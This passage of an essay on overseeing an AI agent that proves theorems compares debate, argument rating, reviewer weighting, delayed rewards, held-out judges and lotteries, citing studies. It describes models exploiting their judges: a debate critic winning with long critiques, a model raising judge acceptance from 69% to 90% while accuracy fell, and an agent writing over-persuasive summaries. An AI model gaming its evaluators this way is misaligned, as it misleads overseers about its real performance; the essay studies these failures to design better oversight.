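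Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested whether more capable models would understand written criteria better. One model labelled texts according to a criterion, and another tried to infer the criterion from the labels. Of 1,270 criteria, 884 were still getting easier to pass on as models became more capable, and 321 had already reached the target level. The other 65 levelled off below it. These came from four fields, including peer review, and many depended on the identity of the author or the audience. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed at least moderately on about three quarters of those, so people can share a standard that they can't yet explain to a machine.

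A panel that wrote down its criteria for the 100 theorems would make its judgments more stable and easier to inspect. To pass on any taste the criteria didn't capture, the panel would have to give the ranker examples of its choices, and those examples would also reflect its biases.

### Debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each system is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. For each of the 100 theorems, one model could argue in 150 words that the theorem matters, and another could reply at the same length. The panel could read all 100 exchanges, about 30,000 words, in roughly two hours and then study the ten theorems with the strongest case for their importance.

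In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about little-known science and technology. Human judges chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the claims, accuracy did not improve. An agent that argues for its own theorem is in the same position as that single model, which is a good reason to give the panel an opposing argument as well.

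Even after the gain, the judges' accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate did not help most of the language models that served as judges, so replacing the panel with a model might lose the benefit.

Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. They did this with and without debate, using the true answers only to measure accuracy. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.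 Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. For comparison, training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

At first, though, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain its points. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

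*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive results for debate come from tests where the judge couldn't see the reference material. The two experiments above didn't rely on that advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best for a given gap in skill, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

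Some forms of debate also have mathematical guarantees. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has them for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those whose answer doesn't change when the judgments it depends on are slightly off. Choosing between two theorems of similar importance may not be stable enough.

Both experiments also used questions with known answers. Debate about a theorem's importance could improve validity by bringing out facts the panel had missed, and it would make one-sided persuasion harder. But if the whole panel prefers fashionable topics, both debaters will learn to appeal to that preference.

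### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues designed their dataset for questions that experts may never agree on. Each entry pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it. Experts rate how central, strong, correct and clear the critique is, among other qualities, and give it an overall score from 0 to 1.

One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the same raters scored that critique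 0.95, 1 and 1. People can agree on which critique is better even if they disagree about the foundations of morality.

To test agreement more widely, four to six people rated the same 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. On a measure that combines the different ratings, their first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. The raters' advantage is partly automatic, because the average includes their own ratings. After discussion, their differences from the average fell to between 0.06 and 0.07. Discussion can create agreement without improving judgment, as the NIH panels showed, but these raters had instructions to change a score only for reasons related to the argument itself. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an appeal to intuition was.

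By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). It makes up 60% of that index. Claude Opus 5 had the top score on the index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The score for judging arguments is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the ceiling for that score at about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy.

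For the 100 theorems, panel members would rate arguments about importance. Suppose the agent writes that a theorem removes an assumption from twelve published results, and a critic replies that someone had already removed it from eleven of them. Mathematicians who disagree about the theorem could still agree that the reply is strong. Rating arguments might improve reliability and make it harder for weak arguments to succeed. But there is no agreed rule for turning rated arguments into a ranking of theorems. In the existing data, Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model trained on that data would mostly learn one researcher's standards.

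### Giving more weight to better judges

Once the panel has read its ten theorems, it has to combine its members' scores. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving more weight to reviewers whose past scores were closer to the community's average. If σ is the typical size of a reviewer's error, the best weight is proportional to 1 ÷ σ². A reviewer with a typical error of 1 point would count four times as much as one with a typical error of 2 points. Their combined score would have an expected squared error of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for a plain average.

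The researchers tested this weighting on abstracts from a 2023 neuroscience conference, each of which had about nine reviews. Weighting reduced the squared error of predictions of the community's average score from 0.055 to 0.046. People whose own abstracts scored well were no better at predicting that average, so a distinguished author isn't necessarily a good choice for the panel.

In simulations with three reviews per paper, a more typical number, this kind of weighting did worse than a plain average because there was too little data to tell which reviewers were accurate. Zahorodnii and colleagues also warn that the weighting rewards reviewers for copying each other. Having reviewers rate each other's reviews worked better in the simulations.

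Giving more weight to judges whose scores agree with other judges' scores makes the combined score more reliable, if there is enough data. It could also make the score less valid, because a judge who recognises important work before everyone else will look inaccurate and lose influence. Overseers could avoid this by comparing each judge's scores with what the work later led to, but that takes much longer.

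### Waiting until others use the results

Developers could apply the same idea to the agent by holding back part of its reward until other people use its results. All 100 theorems would go into a public library. After two years, say, the agent would earn credit for each theorem that independent authors had used in their own proofs. Unlike the other methods, this one would also assess the 90 theorems the panel never read, if other people could find them.

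If a result's importance lies in its consequences, a delayed reward based on later use would be more valid than a panel's first impression. It would also be harder to manipulate, because a flattering introduction is not enough to get strangers to use a theorem. The reward would have to exclude uses in later papers by the same agent or closely related agents.

The delay is a serious problem for training. A company may have replaced the agent long before two years are up, and the results could then only help train its successors. Two years is also far too short to judge work like Riemann's geometry. Counting uses would also favour dull technical lemmas.

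AI might shorten the wait to learn whether a new theorem is useful, because agents working on thousands of problems could find a use for it within days. But if those agents share the training of the agent that produced the theorem, it may be useful only for the kinds of problems such agents tend to work on.

### Keeping some judges out of training

A faster check is to have a second group of judges score the agent's work, without using their scores in training. If the work keeps impressing the first group but not the second, the agent has probably learned to exploit the first group's weaknesses.

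*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of what such a check could catch. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. In one case, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%, so anyone who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have thought the model was improving. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.

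Wang could detect the problem because the answers were known. There are no known answers for the 100 theorems, so a second panel would have to serve as the check by reading the same ten as the first. The second panel would probably give lower scores even if nothing had gone wrong, because of the optimizer's curse. A gap between the two panels' scores that keeps growing during training would be a better warning sign.

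The second panel also needs different weaknesses from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by one AI judge, and on 82 of them the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may have been wrong, but the result still suggests that another language model would be a weak check. Human judges from a neighbouring field might be better, though they would miss any bias they share with the first panel.

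This method mainly shows whether the training judges are still resisting optimisation, and doesn't improve them. It also becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing whichever version of the agent the second panel prefers, because they are then selecting for versions that exploit that panel's weaknesses too.

### Lotteries among good candidates

The lottery that Fang and colleagues suggested for the best grant applications could also work for the 100 theorems. A judge would score short summaries, keep the top 30 and draw 10 of them at random for the panel to read.

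The table gives the selection model's rough estimates of the average importance of the ten chosen theorems, in standard deviations above the average theorem, when one judge scores the summaries and agreement between judges is 0.34. In the last row, the judge is unbiased, but the agent has learned to write summaries so persuasive that the judge chooses ten theorems of average importance.

| Situation | Ten highest scores | Ten drawn from the top 30 |
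|---|---|---|
| Judges share only importance | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Half of what judges share is bias | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Ten ordinary theorems have irresistible summaries | 0 | about 0.5 |

The lottery gives up about a third of the gain when the scores are honest but does much better when the agent has captured the top places. It also weakens the incentive to capture them. Every theorem in the top 30 has the same one in three chance of selection, so moving from 25th place to first achieves nothing. Moving from 31st place to 30th still helps, so the agent keeps some incentive to polish summaries.

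A lottery doesn't make the scores more reliable, and its validity still depends on the judge who picks the 30. Overseers could test that judge by reserving two of the panel's ten places for theorems drawn at random from those outside the top 30. Over 50 batches, the panel would read 100 theorems that the judge had passed over. If one in twenty of the theorems passed over were excellent, the panel could expect to find about five.
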